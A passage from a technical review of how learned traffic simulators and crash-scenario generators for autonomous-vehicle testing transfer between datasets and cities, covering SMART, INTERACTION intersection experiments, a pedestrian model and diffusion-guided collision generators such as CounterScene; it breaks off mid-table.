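A model can also represent the scene correctly but generate a response that is normal in the source and unusual in the target. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary traffic stays safe because of particular behaviors, such as a car yielding, a driver keeping a gap, or a pedestrian waiting before stepping out. A generator that gets the frequency of these behaviors wrong also misrepresents how dangerous the traffic is.

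In a toy example with invented numbers, drivers at a certain kind of crossing yield in 80% of encounters in the source city and 40% in the target city. The two cities have identical junctions, traffic density and recording equipment. A developer takes a generator that has learned the source rate exactly and uses it in the target city without retraining.

| | Source city | Target city | Transferred generator in the target |
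|---|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Driver does not yield | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The tested vehicle meets a non-yielding driver in 20% of simulated encounters, compared with 60% of real ones. If it crashes in 5% of encounters with non-yielding drivers and in no others, 1,000 encounters would produce about 10 crashes in simulation and about 30 in reality. On a route with five independent encounters, the chance of meeting no non-yielding driver is 33% in simulation (0.8⁵) and 1% in reality (0.4⁵).

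Every path in this simulation could be realistic and safe. A car slows smoothly, stops, waits and moves off, as 40% of local drivers do, without leaving its lane or hitting anyone. If the law requires drivers to yield at the crossing, the generated traffic obeys it more often than real traffic does. The error is only in the proportion of drivers who yield, so inspecting individual paths cannot reveal it.

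Common measures also miss most of this error. Suppose the generator produces 32 futures for each scene, as in the Sim Agents task, and each future has an independent 20% chance of containing a non-yielding driver. At least one will contain such a driver 99.9% of the time, so a measure like minADE, which counts only the path closest to the recorded one, will nearly always give a good result. A score based on the probability of the recorded outcome does better. If it measured yielding directly, the transferred generator would average 0.44 (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), and a generator with the correct local rate of 60% would average 0.52. A threefold error in exposure would therefore lower the score by 0.08. The actual Sim Agents score doesn't measure yielding, so the error would affect it only indirectly, through speeds, accelerations and distances.

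Conversely, a generator trained in the city where 40% of drivers yield and used in the one where 80% do would produce three times as many non-yielding drivers as that city really has. This error is less dangerous, but a developer who tuned a vehicle on this traffic might make it too cautious to get through a junction.

### Cues that hold only in the source

A model may predict behavior well in the source data by relying on a *shortcut*, a cue that is correlated with the right answer there but does not cause it. Suppose drivers in the source city who are going to yield start braking well before the crossing. The model can then predict yielding from a car's recent speed and ignore the pedestrian. In a target city with speed bumps before the crossings, every driver brakes early, so the model generates cars that stop even when nobody is crossing.

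*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several shortcuts found in driving policies, including copying the previous action and relying on the vehicle's own speed and acceleration. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) cites evidence that policies given the vehicle's past motion do very well in open loop but worse in closed loop, probably because of such shortcuts. Generators may have a similar weakness. *Path Diffuser* (2025) says that methods that depend on road users' past movements often overfit and replay recorded behavior.

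Tests on the original recordings often fail to reveal the problem, because a car's next few seconds there closely follow from its last few. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test from Waymo data in which the same one second of history leads to several different goals, such as turning left, turning right or changing lanes. A policy that only extends its past motion cannot reach all of them. They report that combining imitation with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards in simulation, made the policy safer and more adaptable than imitation alone.

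The most direct evidence about interactions comes from trajectory predictors. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, measured how much each surrounding road user helps or harms a prediction. They used Shapley values, which average the change in error from adding one road user to many different combinations of the others. They then compared the average error (minADE, in meters) when the predictor received all surrounding road users, only the helpful ones, or none:

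| Predictor | Dataset | All | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |

Information about surrounding traffic reduces QEANet's error by only 6 centimeters, and removing the harmful part of that information would reduce it by another 9. The harmful effect was stronger on validation scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the predictor had memorized irrelevant details. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds. The road users that were helpful varied across the five versions almost as much as if they had been picked at random.

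MTR seems to do much better, benefiting a lot from the surrounding traffic and losing almost no accuracy to road users that harm its predictions. But it still uses some shortcuts. When Jost and colleagues removed road users that human labelers had marked as irrelevant to the outcome, MTR's error changed by an average of 12.7%, up or down, and the error of EDA, a similar predictor, changed by 17.0%. Removing the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 61.7% and EDA's by 72.7%.

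The "only helpful" figures are somewhat optimistic, since Jost and colleagues used the recorded future to decide which neighbors were helpful, and any selection of that kind lowers the error. The disagreement between seeds is harder to dismiss, because if five copies of a predictor trained on the same data rely on different neighbors, most of them have probably not found the actual causes of drivers' behavior. But the experiment used only the original datasets, so it can't show how many meters of error these shortcuts would add in a new city.

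Location itself can be a cue. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tests a camera-based driving policy on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. The policy scored 93.7 out of 100 with cameras and 72.9 without them. Replacing the camera input with stored impressions from earlier drives within 20 meters of the same spot raised the score to 91.1, although the policy had no view of the current traffic. With stored impressions, it drove more cautiously than with cameras, especially where dense traffic was likely.

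Knowledge of a particular place can therefore replace most of what the cameras provide, at least over the benchmark's four-second horizon. The score fell much further on two closed-loop benchmarks with more demanding scenes, and such knowledge would be useless in a city with no earlier drives. Ordinary policies may not depend on it. Löwens and colleagues tested camera-based policies on geographically separate data and found no support for the idea that they overfit to locations.

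### Small errors that compound

The remaining failure is that small errors grow in closed loop. A simulated car that follows its leader a little too closely may drift closer still, and the error can spread because the other cars in generated traffic respond to it. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that the open-loop accuracy of imitation-trained policies improves steadily during training while their closed-loop scores fluctuate.

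Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert, π is the policy that imitates it, J is the expected total cost of a drive, and T is the number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert encounters.

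The square comes from a simple argument. At each step the policy has a probability of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. A mistake at the first step costs T, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is at most about:

ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

This sum is never more than T²ε. For the 80 steps of a Sim Agents rollout and an error rate of 0.1%, the sum is 3.2 and the bound is 6.4. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.08. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, because the total extra cost can't exceed T. At 80 steps, the quadratic bound is therefore uninformative once the error rate passes 1.25%.

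This is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that if the expert could always recover from a mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches. A car in traffic can often recover, for example by dropping back when it has come too close to another, but it cannot recover from a collision.

Counting disagreements with an expert is also a poor measure for a traffic generator, because drivers vary. In the toy example, a perfect generator for the target city would yield at random in 40% of encounters, and it would differ from the recorded driver in 48% of them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze training with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a model for giving the recorded action a high probability. They prove that if the expert always does the same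 thing in the same situation, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's needs to grow only in proportion to T. For experts who act partly at random, as drivers appear to, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in general.

How quickly errors grow may also depend on the type of output. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, such as an exact acceleration, but at most polynomially when the model picks from a list of discrete tokens. This might favor next-token models over models that output accelerations, but the proof concerns general control problems and does not establish a ranking of traffic generators.

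All of these results assume that the model later drives among the same drivers and roads that produced its training data. In a transfer, the expert is the target city's drivers, and ε is how often the model disagrees with them in the situations they encounter. The inequality still holds with that ε, but a low error rate in Boston does not guarantee a low ε in Singapore.

### Adding more data from the source city

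Recording more traffic in the source city corrects some of these failures but not others. It can't correct the yielding rate, because more data only makes the estimate of the source city's 80% rate more precise. The standard error falls from 4 percentage points with 100 recorded encounters to 0.4 with 10,000, but the rate is still 40 points too high for the target city.

More source data can help with an unfamiliar situation only if that situation occurs where the data is collected. More driving in Boston will eventually include more five-way junctions and double-parked trucks, but no streets where traffic keeps left.

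More data should weaken shortcuts that arise by chance, such as the irrelevant details that QEANet seems to have memorized, but not cues that hold throughout the source city. If Boston drivers always brake early before they yield, training on a thousand more hours of Boston driving will strengthen the learned association between early braking and yielding.

More data does more to reduce compounding errors, but its variety matters more than its amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that plain imitation can avoid compounding if the expert's data cover a sufficiently wide spread of situations. Ordinary recordings contain few examples of drivers correcting a bad position, because drivers seldom get into one. Ross and colleagues let the policy drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. Nobody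 can ask the drivers in an old recording, so Wu and colleagues instead randomly replace some movements with similar ones during training, which teaches the model to continue from slightly wrong positions. The corrections it learns are still those of the source city's drivers, so a model trained on Boston data that drifts too close to the car ahead will return to the gap that is normal in Boston.

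## Traffic simulators trained on one dataset and run on another

Wu and colleagues trained SMART, their next-token model, on nuPlan data and scored the traffic it generated on Waymo maps. This is one of the few transfer tests of a scenario generator itself. They also tested simpler versions of the model, and comparing the results helps separate the effect of unfamiliar drivers from the effect of how a model represents roads and motion.

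### How SMART works

Wu and colleagues call the half-second movements in SMART's vocabulary *tokens*. The k-disks clustering algorithm picks them from the recordings. The version they used for the transfer test has 7 million parameters and 1,024 tokens for each type of road user.

To convert a recording into tokens, the software repeatedly picks the listed movement that ends closest to the car's recorded position. It starts each search from the end of the previous token, not from the car's previous recorded position. Suppose a car travels 5.3 meters every half-second and the list contains only movements of 5.0 and 5.5 meters. Matching each half-second separately would give 5.5 every time, and after three steps the car would be 0.6 meters too far ahead. Starting from the end of the previous token, the software picks 5.5, then 5.0, then 5.5, and the error never exceeds 0.2 meters.

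This matching also prepares the model for closed-loop use, because its training inputs contain slightly wrong positions followed by corrections. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *UniMM* that the matching amounts to training on closed-loop samples. On part of the Waymo validation data, their own token-based model scored 0.667 for realism when they trained it on unmodified recordings and 0.759 with rolling matching. Wu and colleagues add noise by randomly swapping some tokens for similar ones, which serves the same purpose.

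The software also cuts every lane into segments of at most 5 meters and matches each to one of 1,024 typical road pieces. The same curve may have different numbers of points in two datasets, but after this step both versions should become chains of similar short pieces.

The network then learns two prediction tasks together. One is to predict the next road piece along a lane from the pieces before it, which teaches the network how roads continue. The other is to predict each road user's next movement from its past movements, the nearby road pieces and the movements of others within 50 meters. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

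loss = − Σ log p(next road piece | earlier pieces) − Σ log p(next movement | past movements, road, neighbors)

To generate traffic, the model samples each next movement from the five that it considers most likely, adds it to the scene, and repeats.

### From nuPlan to Waymo

Wu and colleagues compared a SMART model trained only on nuPlan with one of the same size trained only on Waymo data. Both generated traffic for Waymo scenes, and the 2024 version of the Sim Agents score gave these results:

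| Trained on | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map use | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.759 | 0.476 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 1.41 m |
| nuPlan | 0.721 | 0.431 | 0.781 | 0.810 | 2.57 m |

The transfer gap in realism is 0.038, small enough for the transferred model to match Huang and colleagues' diffusion model, which scored 0.720 after training on Waymo data. Of the three components, interaction declined least and map use most.

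SMART's transfer looks much worse when measured by displacement error, since its minADE rose by 83%. The diffusion model with the same realism score had a minADE of only 1.47 meters. The two measures can disagree because a car can have a plausible speed and stay in its lane while ending up far from the recorded position. If every generated future for a car is just 0.3 m/s too fast, the average displacement over eight seconds grows by about 1.2 meters (0.3 × 4), which is roughly how much SMART's minADE rose.

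*On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) offers a rough yardstick for the realism gap by testing a different simulator, NIVA, on Waymo scenes after training it on less Waymo data. Compared with training on the full dataset, training on 20% of it lowered NIVA's realism by 0.018, and training on 10% lowered it by 0.057. Moving SMART from Waymo to nuPlan training data therefore lowered realism about as much as removing 80 to 90% of NIVA's Waymo data. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the size of the nuPlan training set explains much of SMART's gap, because that set had about 72% as many motion tokens as Waymo's (0.13 billion against 0.18 billion).

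No city in the test appears in both datasets, but three of nuPlan's four cities are American, as are all of Waymo's. Most drivers in the training data therefore kept to the right and followed fairly similar rules. Transferring a simulator from Boston to Singapore could be much harder.

### Representation and the transfer gap

In an *ablation*, researchers add or remove parts of a model to see what each contributes. Wu and colleagues started with a plain version that turns only motion into tokens. They trained each version once on Waymo data and once on nuPlan data, and tested both on Waymo's validation scenes:

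| Version | Interaction, Waymo-trained | Interaction, nuPlan-trained | Map use, Waymo-trained | Map use, nuPlan-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.827 | 0.593 | 0.857 | 0.603 |
| With road tokens | 0.807 | 0.696 | 0.840 | 0.724 |
| With road tokens and motion noise | 0.801 | 0.747 | 0.837 | 0.741 |
| Full design | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.851 | 0.797 |

The plain version was the best of the four when trained on Waymo data and by far the worst when trained on nuPlan. The full design reduced the gap between Waymo-trained and nuPlan-trained scores from 0.234 to 0.018 for interaction and from 0.254 to 0.054 for map use. A little of the reduction in the interaction gap came from a lower Waymo-trained score (0.827 to 0.803), but most came from better transfer. Road tokens alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in the nuPlan-trained scores on both measures.

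All four versions were trained on the same nuPlan data and tested on the same Waymo data, so differences in driving habits between the datasets can't explain why the plain version did so much worse than the full one. Much of the plain version's performance loss must have come from how it represented roads and motion and how it was trained to use those representations.

The plain version's low interaction score probably reflects errors in interpreting the lane map rather than a difference in how nuPlan and Waymo drivers interact. The score includes collisions and distances to other objects, and a model that misinterprets the lanes will send cars into each other regardless of what it has learned about yielding. The interaction and map scores also fell and recovered together, which is consistent with this explanation.

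The ablation doesn't separate recording shift from layout shift. Road tokens might help because they hide differences in map format, or because short pieces of road make an unfamiliar junction resemble familiar ones. The ablation also doesn't show how much drivers differ. The remaining interaction gap of 0.018 could include some behavior shift, and the score doesn't measure yielding directly, so any of the rows could have a wrong yielding rate.

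Another comparison by Wu and colleagues also suggests that representation matters. They replaced the k-disks lists with a learned tokenizer, a small neural network that learns its own codes for compressing movements and road pieces. Trained on Waymo, it did slightly better than k-disks on all three components. Trained on nuPlan, it scored 0.687 on interaction, against 0.785 for k-disks, and 0.703 on map, against 0.797. Wu and colleagues suspect that the learned tokenizer memorized its training dataset. In this test and the ablation, a developer who looked only at results on the source data would have chosen the model that transferred worse.

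Wu and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens are very effective at removing the gap between datasets. In their reimplementation of MVTE, a simulator that predicts continuous positions, adding data from other datasets made the results on Waymo worse than training on Waymo alone. But the plain version of SMART also uses motion tokens, and it transferred badly. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that training on closed-loop samples helps more than using tokens, at least on Waymo. One of their models outputs continuous paths and scored 0.763 with such samples, about the same as their token-based model at 0.762. They tested both models only on Waymo data, so the results don't show whether the continuous model would transfer as well as the token-based one.

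Other researchers have criticized SMART's tokens. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, argue that a vocabulary needs massive amounts of data to generalize, and that rounding errors can accumulate over long paths. *TrajTok* (2025) points out that k-disks produces noticeably asymmetric movements, and makes its own vocabulary symmetric by adding mirror images of the recorded paths. Symmetry could matter for transfer between countries that drive on different sides, since the tightest turns at a junction are to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore. However, the reported gain of 0.0038 in realism was measured on Waymo scenes, so it doesn't show whether the method helps when the driving side changes.

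### The remaining gap in motion

Motion scores improved less than the others in the ablation. The gap between Waymo and nuPlan training was 0.083 for the plain version and still 0.037 for the full one. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the nuPlan model (continued its training) for one epoch, a single pass through the Waymo data:

| Training | Motion | Interaction | Map use | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
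| Waymo only | 0.454 | 0.803 | 0.851 | 1.51 m |
| nuPlan only | 0.416 | 0.785 | 0.797 | 2.30 m |
| nuPlan, then one epoch on Waymo | 0.431 | 0.809 | 0.856 | 1.57 m |

Displacement error recovered 93% of its loss, and the interaction and map use scores ended slightly above those of the model trained only on Waymo. The motion score recovered just 40%. One epoch on Waymo's training set covers about 480,000 scenes, more than the 300,000 nuPlan scenes that the model had learned from before.

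Wu and colleagues attribute the gap in motion to labeling, because the accuracy of recorded positions and headings differs considerably between the datasets. This is plausible because the motion score includes linear and angular acceleration, which are very sensitive to small errors in position and heading. A generator trained on smooth labels would produce smooth driving and lose points on a dataset with jittery labels, even if the real drivers in both datasets moved in the same way.

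They did not test this explanation, and others would also fit the results. Drivers in the Waymo cities may accelerate differently. The vocabulary may also contribute, since a list of movements collected from nuPlan would match Waymo's drivers less well, and fine-tuning the network would not change the list. One test would be to add realistic label noise to the nuPlan recordings before training and see whether the motion score on Waymo rises.

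### Later simulators

Very few researchers have repeated SMART's cross-dataset test. Its predecessor, *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023), was adapted to nuScenes through further training on that dataset. Most newer simulators, including NIVA and UniMM, use only Waymo data for training and scoring. *TrajTok* and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) do the same. Both build on SMART, and they scored 0.7852 and 0.7855, near the top of the 2025 leaderboard.

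Studies that use two datasets usually keep them separate. *MDG* (2025) uses Waymo data for traffic simulation and nuPlan for planning. Rowe and colleagues trained separate versions of their scene generator on the two datasets. Their nuPlan version also takes the city as an input, so using it in a fifth city would require labeling that city as Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas or Singapore. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) evaluates SMART and three other models on nuPlan, all originally built for Waymo or nuScenes, but it reimplements them on nuPlan rather than testing whether the original versions transfer.

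The exceptions are narrower tests. Jing and colleagues took a generator trained on nuScenes and ran it on nuPlan scenes without retraining, but that generator is designed to cause collisions. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses a policy to control all 32 road users in Waymo scenes. In its transfer tests on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, the policy controls only the automated vehicle, and the other road users follow their recorded paths.

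The main evidence on how ordinary traffic generators transfer comes from one model, tested in one direction between one pair of datasets. Developers compete over differences on Waymo that are far smaller than the score lost in transfer between datasets. The best UniMM model beat the largest SMART model by 0.007 on the 2024 score, less than a fifth of SMART's transfer gap.

### A vehicle agent at two intersections

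A smaller experiment measures interactions more directly. Hu, Yu and colleagues (*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, 2026) trained a simulated driver at one intersection in the INTERACTION dataset (MA) and ran it at another (GL). Both intersections are in the United States, and drones filmed both, so the recording methods are nearly the same.

MA and GL have different right-of-way rules. According to Zhan and colleagues, MA is an all-way stop, where every driver must stop and drivers often negotiate who goes first by inching forward. At GL, only the side branches have stop signs. Cars on the main road have the right of way and may pass at 40 km/h or more, while drivers on the side branches can wait for minutes.

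The simulated driver receives its destination and the positions of nearby vehicles, with those hidden from its view masked out. It first learns to imitate recorded movements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its movements, with a higher reward for interactions whose timing and speeds are common in the training recordings. Training at MA therefore explicitly rewards the simulated driver for interacting the way drivers do there.

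Hu and colleagues compared generated and recorded encounters on five measures. Two describe the moment when a driver begins to adjust speed: the time to collision, and the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other. Two more describe the same quantities at the end of the adjustment, and the fifth is the adjustment's duration. For each measure they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. All these results are for GL:

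| Measure | Trained at GL | Trained at MA | MA, then one epoch at GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial time to collision | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| Initial relative speed | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Duration of adjustment | 0.254 | 0.313 | 0.298 |
| Final time to collision | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| Final relative speed | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.052 |

The transferred driver was worse on every measure. Its divergence was 23% higher for the duration of the adjustment, but more than four times as high for the final relative speed. The larger increase for final speed might come from training at the all-way stop, where the other car has usually stopped or is about to, although the experiment can't confirm this.

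Fine-tuning recovered three quarters of the loss in final relative speed but only about a quarter of the loss in final time to collision. An epoch here covers much less data than in the SMART test. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) used its own criteria to extract interactions from the same two intersections, and found 1,938 at GL and 2,769 at MA.

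Hu and colleagues emphasize that the driver trained at MA still beat SMART trained at GL on all five measures. This is weak evidence about transfer, because they gave SMART placeholder map inputs, without the road information that mattered a lot in SMART's own ablation. They also didn't run a version of SMART trained at MA.

The experiment shows that interactions can change measurably between two American intersections. A test between a junction in Boston and one in Singapore would also include this kind of change, so any difference it found should not be attributed entirely to national driving style. Much of the change in this experiment may come from the stop signs, which a map can include.

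### A pedestrian model in traffic that yields more

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly testing an interaction prior, because it changes how willingly drivers yield. Its simulated pedestrian is trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator rather than on recordings. Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, using noisy estimates of the distance, speed and acceleration of the two nearest approaching cars in each lane. It gains 40 points for crossing and loses 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for near misses, running and lost time.

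During training, Wang and colleagues stopped cars from yielding to pedestrians, so the pedestrian could not learn to rely on drivers giving way. Cars still slowed for traffic lights and congestion.

They first moved the trained pedestrian to a new map with similar traffic. The results separate layout from driver behavior fairly well:

| | Crossed | Did not cross in time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
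| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no retraining | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The success rate hardly changed, but collisions rose by about a quarter. The pedestrian was slightly more likely to attempt a crossing and more likely to be hit.

Wang and colleagues then moved the pedestrian to slower, less dense traffic in which drivers yield much more. Collisions were rare even without retraining. After further training in the new traffic, the pedestrian walked across more steadily, hesitating less, abandoning fewer crossings, and running or stepping back less often. They give no figures for these changes in the text.

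The transferred pedestrian was probably still too cautious around drivers who yield. It could react to a braking car, but it had learned in traffic where a car that slowed down might not be slowing for it. This problem did not show up in its collision rate. In tests of an automated vehicle, such pedestrians would hesitate and suddenly retreat more often than pedestrians adapted to traffic where drivers yield.

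This interpretation is uncertain because speed and density changed along with yielding, and the further training could have adapted the pedestrian to any of the three changes. Density alone has a large effect on this model. In the original traffic, the odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold with each step up through three density levels. Extra practice may also have helped regardless of the traffic, since the retrained pedestrian crossed successfully more often on the new map than it ever had on the original one. Changing only the yielding setting would isolate its effect, and giving a second copy the same amount of extra training in the original traffic would show how much practice alone helps.

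The drivers' stronger yielding is also a simulator setting, not a habit measured in a real city, so the experiment can show that a learned expectation about drivers persists after a move but not how large the effect would be between two real cities. Wang and colleagues tested only the safer direction. In the other direction, a pedestrian trained among drivers who yield would move to traffic where they don't, and would be more likely to step in front of a car.

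## Crash-scenario generators moved from nuScenes to nuPlan

Most crash-scenario generators start with a model of ordinary driving and steer its output toward a collision. Both the model and the steering may work less well in a new city. In March 2026, Jing and colleagues published a test of five such generators, which they trained on nuScenes and ran on nuPlan without retraining. Their own method, CounterScene, had the lowest error. They attribute this to the geometry of collisions, which is the same everywhere, and argue that the other methods depend on local habits such as yielding. Their results only partly support this explanation.

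### Searching for a crash among plausible futures

STRIVE, the method of Rempe and colleagues, uses their VAE, in which a vector z for each road user determines that road user's future path. STRIVE starts with the vectors that reproduce a recorded safe scene and adjusts them step by step until a car hits the tested vehicle. The search minimizes a sum of four terms:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

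The first term falls as other road users get closer to the tested vehicle:

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ ‖yᵢₜ − y_test,ₜ‖²

Here yᵢₜ is the position of road user i at time t, and y_test,ₜ is the model's estimate of where the tested vehicle will be. The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest encounter, so the search itself settles on an adversarial agent. L_coll penalizes crashes between the other road users and driving off the road. L_init penalizes departures from the starting vectors, and L_prior penalizes vectors that the learned model considers unlikely:

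L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ log p(zᵢ | X, M),  with γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

N is the number of road users, X their past movements and M the map. Suppose one car, the likely adversary, has 90% of the weight δ. Its γ is then 0.1, so the prior penalizes unusual behavior by that car only a tenth as strongly as it does for a bystander far from the tested vehicle. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions difficult to produce.

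To find out what the learned prior contributes, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method that directly adjusts the accelerations of one preselected car. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the simpler method's adversary accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²) and left the drivable area more often (16.5% against 10.8%). They also searched for a path by which the tested vehicle could have avoided each crash, and found one for 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes and 73.4% of the simpler method's. Both the training and the test used nuScenes, so these figures show only what the prior adds on the dataset it was trained on.

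### Steering a diffusion model

The other methods generate traffic by removing noise and add guidance along the way. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, introduced this approach under the name CTG. At each of 100 denoising steps, a network predicts the mean μ of a slightly cleaner sequence of driving commands. Guidance then shifts that mean:

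μ′ = μ + σ²g,  with g = ∇r(μ)

The function r measures how well the resulting path meets a goal, its gradient g is the direction of change that raises r fastest, and σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. In practice, CTG takes several small gradient steps and limits the total shift, which keeps the sample near the learned model's output.

Zhong and colleagues designed CTG mainly to make traffic follow rules, such as a speed limit or a stop. A developer can make it produce crashes by substituting a function r that rises as two cars approach each other. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between meeting a goal and staying realistic, since a car that must drive far more slowly than normal on a city street is unrealistic however well the model works.

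CTG++, from *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023), lets a user describe the desired traffic in words. A large language model translates the request into a loss function in code, whose gradient guides a diffusion model that generates all road users together. The code can fail to express what the user asked for, and CTG++ has no automatic check for this. It also cannot handle complex requests that involve many features of the map.

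A push toward a crash often works against the learned model, because most recorded drivers avoid crashes. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation*, describe the problem as a conflict of gradients and propose CCDiff to reduce it. They state the goal as a constrained optimization:

maximize E[R]  subject to E[C] ≤ κ

R rewards the desired event, such as a collision. C measures how far simulated behavior departs from behavior in the dataset, and κ is the largest departure allowed. In practice, CCDiff controls realism by limiting how many road users it steers.

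CCDiff chooses which road users to steer by building a graph of who influences whom. The graph starts from the network's attention weights, which measure how much the network uses one road user's state when it predicts another's movement. CCDiff sets each weight to zero unless the pair's time to collision is below a threshold. It then ranks road users by how strongly the graph connects them to others and steers only the highest-ranked. The share of road users with conflicting gradients was 9.1% under CTG and 4.8% under CCDiff. When CCDiff could steer every road user instead of just two, the share of scenes with a collision rose from 40% to 51%, but the final displacement error also rose, from 4.2 to 8.3 meters.

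To generate a crash, all four methods add an objective that brings vehicles together. The learned model determines most of the remaining behavior, including how the adversary approaches and how other traffic responds.

### How CounterScene builds a conflict

CounterScene also guides a diffusion model, but it steers only one road user. It looks for the driver whose behavior kept the recorded scene safe, such as one on a side road who waited for the tested vehicle to pass, and generates a version in which that driver doesn't wait.

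To choose this road user, the software compares the recorded future path of each candidate with that of the tested vehicle. It finds the point on each path that lies closest to the other path, even if the vehicles pass there at different times. The midpoint between these two points is the conflict point c. The tested vehicle reaches its closest point at time t_e, and the other vehicle reaches its own at t_a.

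Each candidate then gets a danger score s, which depends on whether the two vehicles cross paths or travel in roughly the same direction:

s = v_rel / (Δt + 0.5) for crossing paths

s = v_rel / (d_min + 1) for following

Here v_rel is the relative speed in meters per second, Δt the difference in arrival times in seconds, and d_min the smallest distance between the paths in meters. At a relative speed of 8 m/s, a car scores 4 if it arrives 1.5 seconds before or after the tested vehicle, and 2 if the gap is 3.5 seconds. CounterScene picks crossing conflicts over following ones and, among conflicts of the same kind, picks the one with the highest score.

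Jing and colleagues call this causal selection, but the score for crossing paths doesn't depend on which vehicle yielded, so a car that waited for the tested vehicle can score the same as one that the tested vehicle waited for. The method also doesn't check its choice by simulating what would have happened if the chosen car had behaved differently.

The next step is to pull the two paths together. A spatial loss falls as both vehicles get closer to the conflict point at their arrival times:

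L_space = w_s ( ‖x_e(t_e) − c‖ + ‖x_a(t_a) − c‖ )

Two cars can pass through the same point without touching if they arrive at different times, so CounterScene also shrinks the difference in arrival times. Its target for the difference is:

Δt′ = |t_e − t_a| · (1 − p),  for p ≥ 0.5

The variable p runs from 0 to 1. A difference of 3 seconds becomes 1.5 seconds at p = 0.5, 0.6 seconds at p = 0.8 and zero at the end. The main text defines p as progress through the denoising steps, while the appendix defines it as progress through the simulated scene, so it isn't clear which version produced the results. A timing loss then draws the vehicles toward each other at the adjusted times:

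L_time = w_t ‖x_e(t_e) − x_a(t_a)‖

The complete objective adds a penalty on jerky motion:

L = m(p) · (L_space + L_time) + L_jerk

The guidance multiplier m(p) starts at 0.2, begins to rise at p = 0.3 and reaches 3.0 at the end. The guidance gradients change only the adversary's path. The diffusion model, trained on nuScenes, still generates the responses of the other road users.

The timing step contributes most to the collision rate. In tests on nuScenes, removing it lowered the average collision rate from 11.0% to 7.5% and barely changed the displacement error. The choice of adversary had less effect on collisions. When Jing and colleagues picked the adversary at random and kept everything else the same, the collision rate fell only to 10.0%, but the displacement error rose from 0.72 to 1.02 meters.

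These collision rates count only the most dangerous of the 16 versions that Jing and colleagues generated for each scene, both with their own method and with the rival methods. If each version had an independent 3% chance of a crash, at least one of the 16 would contain a crash 39% of the time. The rates therefore measure how often a method can find a crash in a scene given 16 attempts, which may be much higher than the share of all its generated scenarios that end in one.

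### The zero-shot test on nuPlan

For the transfer test, Jing and colleagues selected 100 nuPlan scenes, with 25 each from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They left out queues and long waits and kept scenes in which the tested vehicle could plausibly come into conflict with another road user. They did no tuning on nuPlan. These were the results:

| Generator | ADE at 7 s | FDE at 7 s | Collision rate at 3 s | Collision rate at 5 s | Collision rate at 7 s |
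|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 2.02 m | 5.02 m | 5.4% | 22.8% | 40.2% |
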